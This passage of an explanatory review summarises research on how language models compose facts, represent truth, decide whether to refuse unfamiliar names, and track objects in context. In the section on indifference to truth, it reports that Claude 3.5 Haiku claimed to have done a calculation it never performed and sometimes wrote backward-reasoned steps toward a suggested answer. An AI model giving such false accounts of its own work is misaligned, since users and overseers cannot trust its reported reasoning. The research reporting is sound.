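Some evidence suggests that pretrained language models have the same difficulty. In a 2024 experiment, Biran and colleagues copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one (cited in Venuto and Venuto, 2026, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*). This corrected the models' answers to up to 66% of the two-hop questions they had got wrong. The models had apparently found the bridge, but only after the layers that held the second fact.

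### Why a fact may work in only one direction

The *reversal curse* may have a similar cause. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as "this person composed that piece." The models could not then name the composer when asked about the piece. The researchers also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they are able to make the inference.

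The results of Wang and colleagues suggest why models fail on reversed facts, although the study did not test them. Training on "A's mother is B" strengthens an association that starts from A and produces B, but does not push the network to store one that starts from B and produces A. The fact is then missing from the associations that start from the name in the reversed question, much as it is missing from the layers where it is needed in two-hop questions. If this is right, repeating the same sentence won't help in either case, but training on an example that uses the fact in the role the question requires should.

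### Making composition transfer to new facts

One way to make up for the missing copy is to let different layers use the same stored facts. Wang and colleagues improved accuracy on held-out facts by sharing weights between layers. According to Venuto and Venuto, Kohli and colleagues extended this approach in 2026 with transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. These transformers generalised to held-out facts and could follow longer chains when the layers were repeated more times.

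Venuto and Venuto kept the standard architecture and changed the training data. In their task, as in Wang's, a two-hop question consists of an entity, a first relation and a second relation. They added a second copy of every fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact's relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. The network then reached full accuracy on combinations of held-out facts, although it had never trained on any such combination. Without the second copies, its accuracy stayed near zero.

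The network still failed when only the held-out facts appeared in the new format, so it seems to need other facts in that format to connect the held-out ones with what it has learned about combining facts. It also failed when the researchers removed all the two-hop examples.

This experiment shows that the failure on held-out facts comes at least partly from training, though Wang and colleagues had attributed it to the transformer's architecture. But the network reached full accuracy only with 200 entities. With 2,000, it improved but hadn't reached it by the end of training. It is also unclear how to apply the method to ordinary text, where a fact can appear anywhere in a sentence and nobody can add a placeholder to line it up.

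### Longer chains and early shortcuts

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) studied whether more layers can replace written reasoning. Each prompt lists facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C", and the model has to decide whether a given conclusion follows. They trained each model both to answer directly and to write out a proof, and kept the direct answer from using the proof.

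They also had to remove clues that let a model guess. In the original data, for example, conclusions mentioned more often in a problem were more likely to be provable, with a correlation of 0.43. Adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers reduced the correlation to 0.08.

The training problems needed up to six rounds of deduction. On new problems within that range, an 8-layer model was less accurate when it answered directly than when it wrote out a proof, but at 128 layers the gap closed. On problems that needed more than six rounds, written reasoning still did better. More layers and suitable training can therefore greatly improve unwritten reasoning, but even the 128-layer model didn't learn a procedure that worked equally well for longer proofs. These models were small and, unlike most assistants, read the problem in both directions, so the layer counts may not apply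 to commercial systems.

A shortcut that a model learns early can also make later training less effective. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained models on a shuffled list of assignments, each of which sets a variable by flipping a triangle from its position in the previous assignment. They compared BERT, an older transformer, with ALBERT, a version that uses the same weights in every layer. Both learned chains of four assignments. ALBERT generalised to longer chains, while BERT performed at chance on them.

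Attention patterns may explain the difference between the two models. ALBERT's layers mostly attended to the preceding assignment, as expected if the model followed the chain step by step. BERT's later layers concentrated on one token in the first assignment, which looks like a shortcut. The researchers did not alter these patterns to test whether they caused the difference.

Redman and colleagues then trained smaller versions of both models on one set of flips at a time, and both did badly on chains that mixed the sets. When each new stage of training also combined the new flips with earlier ones, ALBERT did about as well as if it had trained on the full mixture from the start. BERT did not, even though its last stage was the full mixture. Good data may therefore help a model less if it has already learned a shortcut from simpler data.

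### Rewards for using the right facts

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) tried rewarding a model for the intermediate steps as well as the answer. The researchers generated 24,660 multiple-choice questions from a medical *knowledge graph*, a database that records facts as links, for example between a disease and a symptom. The training questions followed chains of one to three links, and the test questions followed chains of up to five. The researchers trained one version of the Qwen3 14B model on worked answers to all the training questions. They trained another on worked answers to about 80% of them, then trained it further on the remaining 5,000 by rewarding it for its answers and for mentioning the entities in the chain.

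The rewarded model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on four-link questions and 11.1 points higher on five-link questions. It wrote out its reasoning, so these gains don't show that it improved at reasoning without written steps.

The reward also may not have taught composition. It measures shared words, so a model can earn it by naming the right entities without connecting them correctly. Before any penalty for repetition, a wrong answer that mentions every entity scores 0.5, while a correct answer that mentions none scores 0.1. The rewarded model was most accurate, at 89.33%, on the five-link questions, which would be surprising if every extra link made a question harder. Longer questions may just contain more clues. The 14B comparison didn't include a model rewarded only for correct answers, so the gain may come partly from reinforcement learning in general.

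### Code and object tracking

Models that train on more code get better at tracking objects described in ordinary English. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* compared base models with versions of the same models that had additional training on code, and the versions with large amounts of extra code clearly did better. Neither extra training on mathematics nor post-training gave a consistent benefit, so additional training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

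Programs constantly give variables new values, which is good practice for tracking an object as it moves from one box to another. Since the test is in English, the models can't have succeeded by memorising lines of code. But code also contains many more sequences of updates than most prose, so the comparison doesn't show whether models learned a general method or became familiar with more patterns. Pretraining on code isn't enough for every kind of tracking, as models pretrained on text and code still performed at chance on StateBench's hardest puzzles.

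### Learning to combine or covering more combinations

The grokking experiment shows that small networks, at least, can do more than memorise the combinations of facts in their training data. The facts that Wang and colleagues allowed in combinations can form about 720,000 two-hop questions. In one run, the training data included roughly 38% of these, and the network eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. In the run that improved soonest, though, the training data included about 95% of the possible questions, so far fewer unseen ones remained to test generalisation.

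A stricter test holds out facts instead of combinations. The model learns each held-out fact in every role it might have in a question, but never together with another fact. If the model has learned a general way of combining facts, it should do as well on the held-out facts as on the others, and adding facts shouldn't require more two-hop examples. It should fail on the held-out facts if it has only covered more combinations.

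Venuto and Venuto's small network passed the first part of this test, which is the best evidence here that models can learn composition from data. The training data still had to include every fact in the second role, but that takes far fewer examples than including every combination. Their network has 4,000 facts and 80,000 possible two-hop questions, and the difference grows quickly as each entity gains more facts. They did not test whether the same number of two-hop examples would be enough for a larger collection of facts.

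Even a correct answer about held-out facts may come from a shortcut. Venuto and Venuto describe a 2026 method by Lin and colleagues that produced correct two-hop answers without two-hop training examples. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a direct association between the first entity and the answer, with no real second step. To rule out such a shortcut, researchers can change the network's internal representation of the bridge entity and check whether the answer changes to match.

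Researchers need to test separately whether a model can handle more steps, because learning to combine new parts doesn't guarantee that it can combine more of them. Lake and Baroni's transformer handled new words almost perfectly but failed on every longer sequence. Outsiders can't run the test with held-out facts on commercial models, because they don't know which facts appeared together in training.

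## Evidence inside the model on knowledge, truth and fiction

When a model gives a wrong answer, its activations may still contain the right one, or at least a sign that the model is about to make a mistake. If so, a lack of information doesn't fully explain the error, and different training might have produced a better answer. But finding information in a network is much easier than showing that the network uses it.

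### Reading activations and changing them

Training a probe for truth starts with statements whose truth the researchers already know. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three sets of 748 pairs, each with a true and a false statement that differ in a single fact. One true statement is "The city of Bokaro is in India." The researchers ask the model whether each statement is true, and record the activations at the last token of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the layers. If h is this list of numbers, the probe computes:

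P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h·θ + b))

The researchers fit the probe by choosing θ and b so that its output is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, then test it on statements left out of the fitting. Because θ has as many numbers as h, we can think of it as a direction. The further the activations lie along that direction, the closer the probe's output is to 1.

A probe's high score shows that the model's activations differ between true and false statements. The model may not use that difference, and the difference may not concern truth. If the true statements in a set also contain more common phrases, a probe can score well by detecting those phrases.

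Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses a direction. They add a multiple of θ to the activations partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and see how the output changes. If the output changes as expected, and adding a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the later layers respond to θ. Adding a very large multiple can still mislead, because it may put the network in a state that ordinary text never produces.

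### Predicting whether an answer will be right

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study from Anthropic, examined whether models can recognise their own ignorance. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions from a model with 52 billion weights, then trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how likely it was to answer correctly. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%, although the model had not been trained to make predictions with such articles in the prompt.

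The table shows how well the predictions separated questions that the model usually got right from the rest. Each score, called AUROC, is the chance that a random question the model usually got right has a higher prediction than a random one from the rest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
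| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but hardly at all to stories, where it predicted a low chance of success for nearly everything. Training on more kinds of task helped even with word problems, which neither training set included.

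These predictions might only reflect how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath's team compared two models that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. On questions that only one of them could answer, that model's average prediction was 5 to 7 percentage points higher than the other's, so the predictions contain a little information about the particular model. The team also retrained the whole network to make these predictions, so the results show what a model can learn to report about itself, not what an ordinary model already uses when it decides whether to answer.

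### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Interventions give better evidence about what models already use. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Most of the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on are zero for any given token. Researchers call the directions *features* because many correspond to something a person can recognise.

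The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The leading "known" feature responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", while the leading "unknown" feature responded to "Turquoise Submarine" and a made-up player, Wilson Brown.

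The researchers then asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every question. When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to that feature's direction, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall, because strengthening it reduced later layers' attention to the name, even when the name was familiar.

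The team had found these features in the pretrained version of the model, before anyone trained it to decline questions. Pretraining therefore produces a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training appears to connect this signal to replies such as "I don't know". However, the effects were weaker in the two larger models tested, and the interventions were about twice the usual size of the activations.

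Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and adds that declining to answer is the default. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, and the model answers only if something else suppresses them.

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name activates features associated with Jordan. These activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features that are active by default, and Claude replies "Basketball". If the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Claude apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, Claude answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays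 chess.

Claude can give a false answer when it recognizes a name but cannot recall the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The "known answer" features were less active than for Jordan, but they still blocked the refusal, even though Claude could not recall a paper by Karpathy. Claude then produced a plausible title based on its association of Karpathy with deep learning. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made Claude decline to answer instead.

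The signal that controls whether the model refuses to answer depends on whether the name is familiar, and is weak evidence of whether the model has the particular fact. This could explain why models sometimes invent more about minor celebrities than about complete strangers. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small follow-up to Ferrando's work, gives another example of a model recognizing a name but getting the fact wrong. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and strengthening or weakening the familiarity features affected this wrong answer in the same way as right ones.

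Anthropic's account is incomplete. The company estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some interventions did not work as predicted. For example, switching on the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

Ferrando's team also found a feature in a small chat model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, among questions the model did not refuse. The same feature was active on ordinary text about things nobody knows yet, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". The model's activations evidently contained some information about which answers were doubtful, even though the model still gave those answers.

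### Directions for true and false

Other researchers have looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. The simplest method averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this and several other probes on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion weights in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). Their statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They also wrote statements that no model could have learned anything about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

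The older probes did moderately well on the subject they were trained on and worse on the others. They often labelled the statements about invented places true or false with high confidence. Similarly, in the fake-citation study, a probe for detecting true general statements did no better than chance at spotting real citations.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe has separate directions for true, false and neither, and it reads every token instead of only the last. It transferred to new subjects better than the other probes. Its true and false directions were far from exact opposites, whereas most of the older work assumes that a statement is false to exactly the extent that it isn't true.

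They then tested whether the models used these directions. They gave the models the words "The city of Riga is in", pushed the activations towards or away from "true", and measured how much the probability of "Latvia" changed compared with that of a random word of the same length. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their own direction and 0.16 for the simple difference of averages. An older probe by Bürger and colleagues had an effect of 0.41, even though it did poorly on new subjects. A direction can therefore influence what a model writes even if it isn't a general marker of truth.

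It isn't obvious why predicting unlabelled text should produce any such direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests that falsehoods tend to appear together, so a model can predict a document better if it assigns a higher probability to further falsehoods after the first. In a collection of annotated news articles, about 2.1% of the events mentioned were labelled certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the observed rate was about 0.09%. This is only weak support, because these labels usually record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so many of the "false" events may be ones that a truthful reporter said did not occur.

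### Detecting made-up answers by sampling

*Semantic entropy*, the method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed for catching confabulations, needs no access to activations. The software samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum covers all the groups. If ten answers all say in different words that someone was born in Vienna, there is one group and H is 0. If they are evenly divided among five cities, H is ln 5, or about 1.6, which suggests that the model is making the answer up. Kadavath's team found that their models were better at judging one of their own answers after seeing several others they had given to the same question.

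Semantic entropy doesn't learn from labelled examples, so it avoids one reason that probes fail on new subjects. Its main weakness is that it misses errors the model makes consistently. If a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai every time, its answers would have a semantic entropy of zero.

Post-training could make this worse by making answers more uniform. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o may choose 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Nothing in the request favors 7, so agreement between samples doesn't always mean that the model has learned something.

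### Fiction, falsehood and unfamiliar names

"The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is correct in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, but the city does not exist. If models represent fiction as a separate category, their activations should distinguish this sentence from both a plain falsehood and a statement about a name that appears in no text.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing this. They gave 21 open models true, false and fictional statements, along with statements about newly invented names. In one experiment, they trained a probe to accept only true statements, then retrained it with the fictional statements labelled true. Of the true statements the first probe had accepted, the retrained probe typically rejected less than 2% for cities, 4% for medicines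 and 8% for word definitions.

We can't tell from this result whether fiction has its own representation. The researchers checked only whether true statements stayed on the right side of the boundary, which they could do whether the fictional statements formed a separate group or lay close to the true ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers put 100 fictional or invented statements into the prompt before asking whether a true statement was correct. After fictional statements about cities, the typical model stopped accepting 27% of the real city facts it had accepted before. This fell to 17% when the researchers used only fictional statements that are correct within their stories. After statements about invented cities, it was 51% to 53%.

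Models therefore react differently to known stories and to newly invented names, but familiarity may explain this without any concept of fiction. The models also assigned higher probabilities to statements from known stories than to statements with invented names, which suggests that they had seen related text before. Similarly, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's "neither" direction could partly be the same signal that Ferrando's team found for unknown players and songs, since every "neither" statement contains unfamiliar names.

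A better test would compare fictional statements with equally familiar falsehoods, and check whether a probe trained on some stories works on others. Researchers would then have to change the activations along the direction the probe finds and see whether the model switches between answering about the story and answering about the real world. Whether models represent fiction separately from falsehood remains an open question until someone does this.

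### Tests of belief and fact

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, because a person can believe something false. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% of the time when X was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

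The newest models tested were more than 90% accurate at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer the convincing explanation that models answer whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. They gave the same task to ten open models and varied the verb. With "vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "seriously doubt", it was 14 points lower. This reversal makes sense if the models are checking facts, because they would then tend to deny that the user doubts a true claim.

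Changing the instructions provides stronger evidence. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", the models answered correctly about false claims 48.3% of the time. Requiring them to check the claim lowered this to 37.2%, and forbidding them to check it raised it to 80.7%. The weights didn't change, so most of these errors don't come from an inability to separate belief from fact.

Nguyen and Salim also reduced the attention from the answer to the claim inside the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%, and the model could still judge whether those claims were true almost as well as before. The other nine models showed little or no consistent benefit. Attention to the claim is therefore a cause of the error in at least one model, but it can't be the whole explanation.

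### Are models indifferent to truth?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Michael Hicks and colleagues applied the term to ChatGPT in 2024. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad summarise their argument, language models have no intentions about the truth of what they write. On this view, "hallucination" is misleading because true and false outputs come from the same process.

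A language model can produce a true answer by a quite different process from an invented one. Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out. Claude gave an answer and said it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation. When they suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to write steps that would lead there. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the activations showed that Claude did compute the square root of 64.

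The evidence suggests that truth affects what a model writes, so models are not "indifferent" to it in that sense. Pushing activations along a truth direction changes the probability of the right word. In the belief tests, models often go wrong because a claim's truth influences an answer it shouldn't affect. But Hicks and colleagues' argument is about intentions, and a probe can't show that a model intends to tell the truth, since a model could represent truth accurately without aiming to be truthful. The evidence therefore leaves open a narrower version of their claim, which depends more on what counts as an intention than on how the network works.

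### How much knowledge goes unused

A rival view is that models already have the knowledge they need, and training has failed to make them use it. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) gives a clear example without looking at activations. The researchers took questions that models answered correctly in two wordings, then had the user insist on a false answer until the model accepted it. In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer 16 times when asked again in the same conversation, and 42 times when the researchers replaced that conversation with a neutral exchange. The conversation had stopped the model from using facts it still had. The Qwen and DeepSeek models tested in the same way showed no reliable difference, so the size of this problem varies between models.

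Post-training may also affect how well a model's answers reflect what it represents. *Represented but misread* argues this from a comparison of probes with the models' own answers before and after post-training. But on its most varied set of facts, post-training changed the true-or-false answers too little in any model to provide much evidence.

Probes alone can easily exaggerate how much a model knows, because a probe learns from thousands of labelled examples that the model doesn't have when it answers. Probes also tend to lose accuracy on unfamiliar subjects, which is where users would most need them. If a person's birthday never appeared in the model's training data, no method of reading the activations can recover it.

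The model can still have a sign in that case that it doesn't know. The interventions in Gemma and Claude show that such a sign exists and controls whether they decline to answer, so hallucination about unfamiliar people is at least partly a limit of training. Half-familiar names are harder because the available signal mostly reflects whether the model recognizes the name. A model that used this signal more consistently would still answer the question about Karpathy rather than decline. Training would have to strengthen the weaker signal about whether the model can recall the particular fact.

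## Evidence inside the model on tracking objects

To solve a boxes puzzle, a model has to link each object to its box and then account for any changes. Researchers study both steps mainly by probing activations and copying them from one prompt into another.

### How a model links an object to its box

Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France. Researchers call this connection *binding*. The model has to represent it in its activations, because the weights can't store a pairing that exists only in this prompt.

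Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that LLaMA 30B marks each pair with a tag. The activations for a name or country e in the k-th pair are roughly:

Γ(e, k) = f(e) + b(k)

Here f(e) represents the word itself and b(k) is the tag. People and countries have separate versions of f and b. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

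If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. When they also swapped the tags on the people, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors instead barely changed accuracy.

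The tags seem to depend on the order in which items appear. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small part of the activations that mostly encodes this order and affects which items the model binds together.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model uses order to retrieve an answer. In one story given to Llama 3 70B, the first character fills a container with beer and the second fills another with coffee. Asked about the second container, the model answers "coffee". Partway through the network, the activations at the last token contain a *pointer*, which amounts to "the second drink". The activations at the token "coffee" contain a matching *address* and a *payload*, which is the word to output. In what the researchers call a *lookback*, attention matches the pointer to the address and copies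 the payload to the last token.

To test this, they took activations at the last token from a second story, where the right answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink mentioned, and copied them into the model's run on the original story. When they copied from layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea". When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. The activations in those layers evidently represented "the first drink".

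### Why long lists cause trouble

The order of pairs in a list predicts a model's answers well when there are two or three pairs, but poorly when there are twenty. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and found that order largely determined the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle of a 20-item list, order accounted for about 20% of the model's answers after an intervention, and its influence spread to neighboring items.

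Two other mechanisms partly make up for this. The *lexical* mechanism finds the word used in the question, such as "Tim", and retrieves what he loves. The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word. It helps with questions such as "Who loves tea?", because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the token "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can't carry any information about tea.

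Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of item i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

The mechanisms point to items p, l and r respectively. N is a bell curve centered on p and is wider in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with position. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 against Gemma 2 2B's output probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Order alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

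The researchers found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. This mixture could help explain why models sometimes confuse neighboring items in a long list. Adding filler text between the items weakened the lexical mechanism and made the order signal less precise, which may be one reason models have trouble with facts in the middle of long prompts.

### Updating a record or gathering facts at the end

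Tang and colleagues studied what happens when objects move, which they don't in those lists. They used the seven-box puzzle with the apple and the peach, with up to 12 put, remove and move operations and at most three of 100 possible objects in each box. The prompt ends with words such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue it.

A model could keep a record of all seven boxes and update it after every sentence, or it could work out the contents of just one box when the prompt asks about it. To test which happens, Tang's team trained two sets of probes on the activations at the last token. The first set predicted where each object was, with the seven boxes and "nowhere" as the options. For objects mentioned in the puzzle, these probes were less than 30% accurate at every layer of CodeLlama 13B, where chance is about 12%. The second set predicted only whether each object was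 in the box being asked about. These probes were nearly 90% accurate, where chance is about 50%. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results.

These figures exaggerate the contrast, because most mentioned objects aren't in the queried box and a probe could score well by nearly always predicting no. The probes' success at identifying the objects that were there is more informative. At the end of the prompt, they found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. Similar probes read the activations at each operation to test whether the model had computed the affected box's new contents. They found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their placements were correct. This supports the view that the model gathers the facts at the end.

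Once the model reaches the question, it seems to combine the relevant sentences in parallel. If it worked through the updates in order, with each layer applying the next one, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers, but the team found no such pattern.

A simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) read Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each sentence in stories about people carrying objects between rooms. A linear probe located the objects 42% of the time, while a decoder that kept its own record of where people were and what they were holding located them 98% of the time.

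The activations therefore contain good information about what each sentence changes. But Liu's decoder did much of the tracking itself, with a built-in rule that an object moves with its holder, so its success doesn't show that Qwen keeps an up-to-date record.

Interventions also support late gathering. In a prompt from *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026), Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and then their contents are swapped. If Gemma 2 9B updated both boxes as soon as it read the swap, its activations at the end of that sentence should contain the new arrangement. Copying those activations from a different puzzle affected the answer about only one box. Copying activations from the point where the model answers had a stronger effect, and it changed the answers about every box.

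The word "sock" also reached the answer directly from its first mention, without passing through Box R. The model seems to keep the swap as a redirection, so that when asked about Box R, it looks up whatever the prompt originally put in Box S. The researchers found similar behavior in three other Gemma and Llama models, but they mainly studied puzzles with a single swap.

### A tag on the object

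Adding an object is easy to explain as another case of binding. CodeLlama uses largely different attention heads for the put operation than for the opening description, but it passes on information about order in the same part of the activations for both. Removing an object is harder to explain, because the earlier sentence that places it in the box is still in the prompt.

Tang's team found that when an object is removed from a box, the model becomes less likely, relative to other objects, to name it in the answer, even when the question is about a different box. They suspected that the model attaches a "remove tag" to the object itself, whichever box it is in.

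They trained probes to tell whether an object was present in a box, absent from it or removed from it. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could read the removal at both "jar" and "2". They then erased this signal from one token at a time. Erasing it at "jar" could bring the jar back into the answer, but erasing it at "2" did not, so the model wasn't using the information there that linked the removal to Box 2.

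This shortcut works in the original puzzles because each object exists only once. Tang's team therefore wrote three kinds of puzzle where the shortcut should fail, with 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag at the best single layer corrected those errors.

| Puzzle | 13B failures | 70B failures | 13B repaired | 70B repaired |
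|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first puzzle is a slightly unfair test, since the instruction is impossible to follow and a reader might assume the writer meant Box 3. The other two have clear answers. The repairs show that the tag causes many of the failures in the first two puzzles. In the third, the model also has to recognise that the peach came back after its removal, which may be why erasing the tag helps the 13B model less. The 70B model failed only about three of these puzzles, too few for its repair rate to mean much.

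The larger model succeeds on the other 297 or so, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the object's tag alone. Tang and colleagues found signs of a weaker mechanism that takes the box into account. Erasing the tag isn't a practical remedy, because it also brings back objects that really are gone.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and had to complete the sentence without written reasoning. They were bad at the puzzle in this format. When one operation affected the queried box, Llama 3.1 70B gave its exact contents only 29% of the time, but this rose to 91% when the prompt included two worked examples. The results may therefore be weak evidence about a newer model that writes down the contents after every move. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps helps because the signals then have to last over shorter stretches of text.

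### Old values that remain available

A model that gathers facts at the end also has to select between old and new ones. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined dialogues in which a user changes a detail of a request. After the change, probes could still read the old value where it was first mentioned with 87–90% accuracy and the new value where it was introduced with 89–94% accuracy.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B by repeatedly reassigning one variable, and 331 of the model's 333 errors were old values of that variable. In a separate set of dialogues about changing preferences, a probe could usually identify the current preference even when the model answered with an old one. The probe gave the current preference an average probability of 85%, compared with 3–6% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

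The model had the information but put too much attention on old values. When it answered with an old value, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly, after adjusting for prompt length. Old values can together get more attention than the current one even if the current one has the highest individual score, because attention weights are proportional to e^score. If the current value scores one point more than each of four old values, it gets about 2.7 times as much attention as any one of them, but the four together get about 60% of the total.

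Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of these errors in several model families and did hardly any harm to answers that were already right. Since the weights didn't change, the models could evidently produce the right answer once they selected the right value.

Another experiment suggests that the model makes this selection late. In the small model Pythia-160M, repairing the activations at the update corrected 93% of failures when the question came immediately afterwards. The same repair corrected only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came between the update and the question.

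### Transformers that combine updates

Transformers can learn to do more than gather facts at the end. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained several small language models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of all the objects after every shuffle.

They learned to combine neighboring shuffles in rounds, much like the team that combines swaps into pairs and then fours. After layer l, the activations at position t represent the combined effect of the last 2^l shuffles:

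h(t, l) = a(t − 2^l + 1) · … · a(t)

At the eighth shuffle, for example, the first layer combines shuffles 7 and 8, the second covers 5 to 8, and the third covers all eight. Consistent with this, the number of arrangements that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and copying activations between sequences affected the answers in the expected pattern. The researchers found no sign that the models applied the shuffles one at a time.

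Some models used a variation. They first computed whether the sequence amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements. They then combined shuffles to find the rest of the answer. These models generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training.

Earlier training affected which method a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the plain method, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn the variation. First training a model to predict only odd or even pushed it towards the variation. But *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) points out that such experiments don't show whether models use these methods to understand ordinary language, and Li, Guo and Andreas also leave this open.

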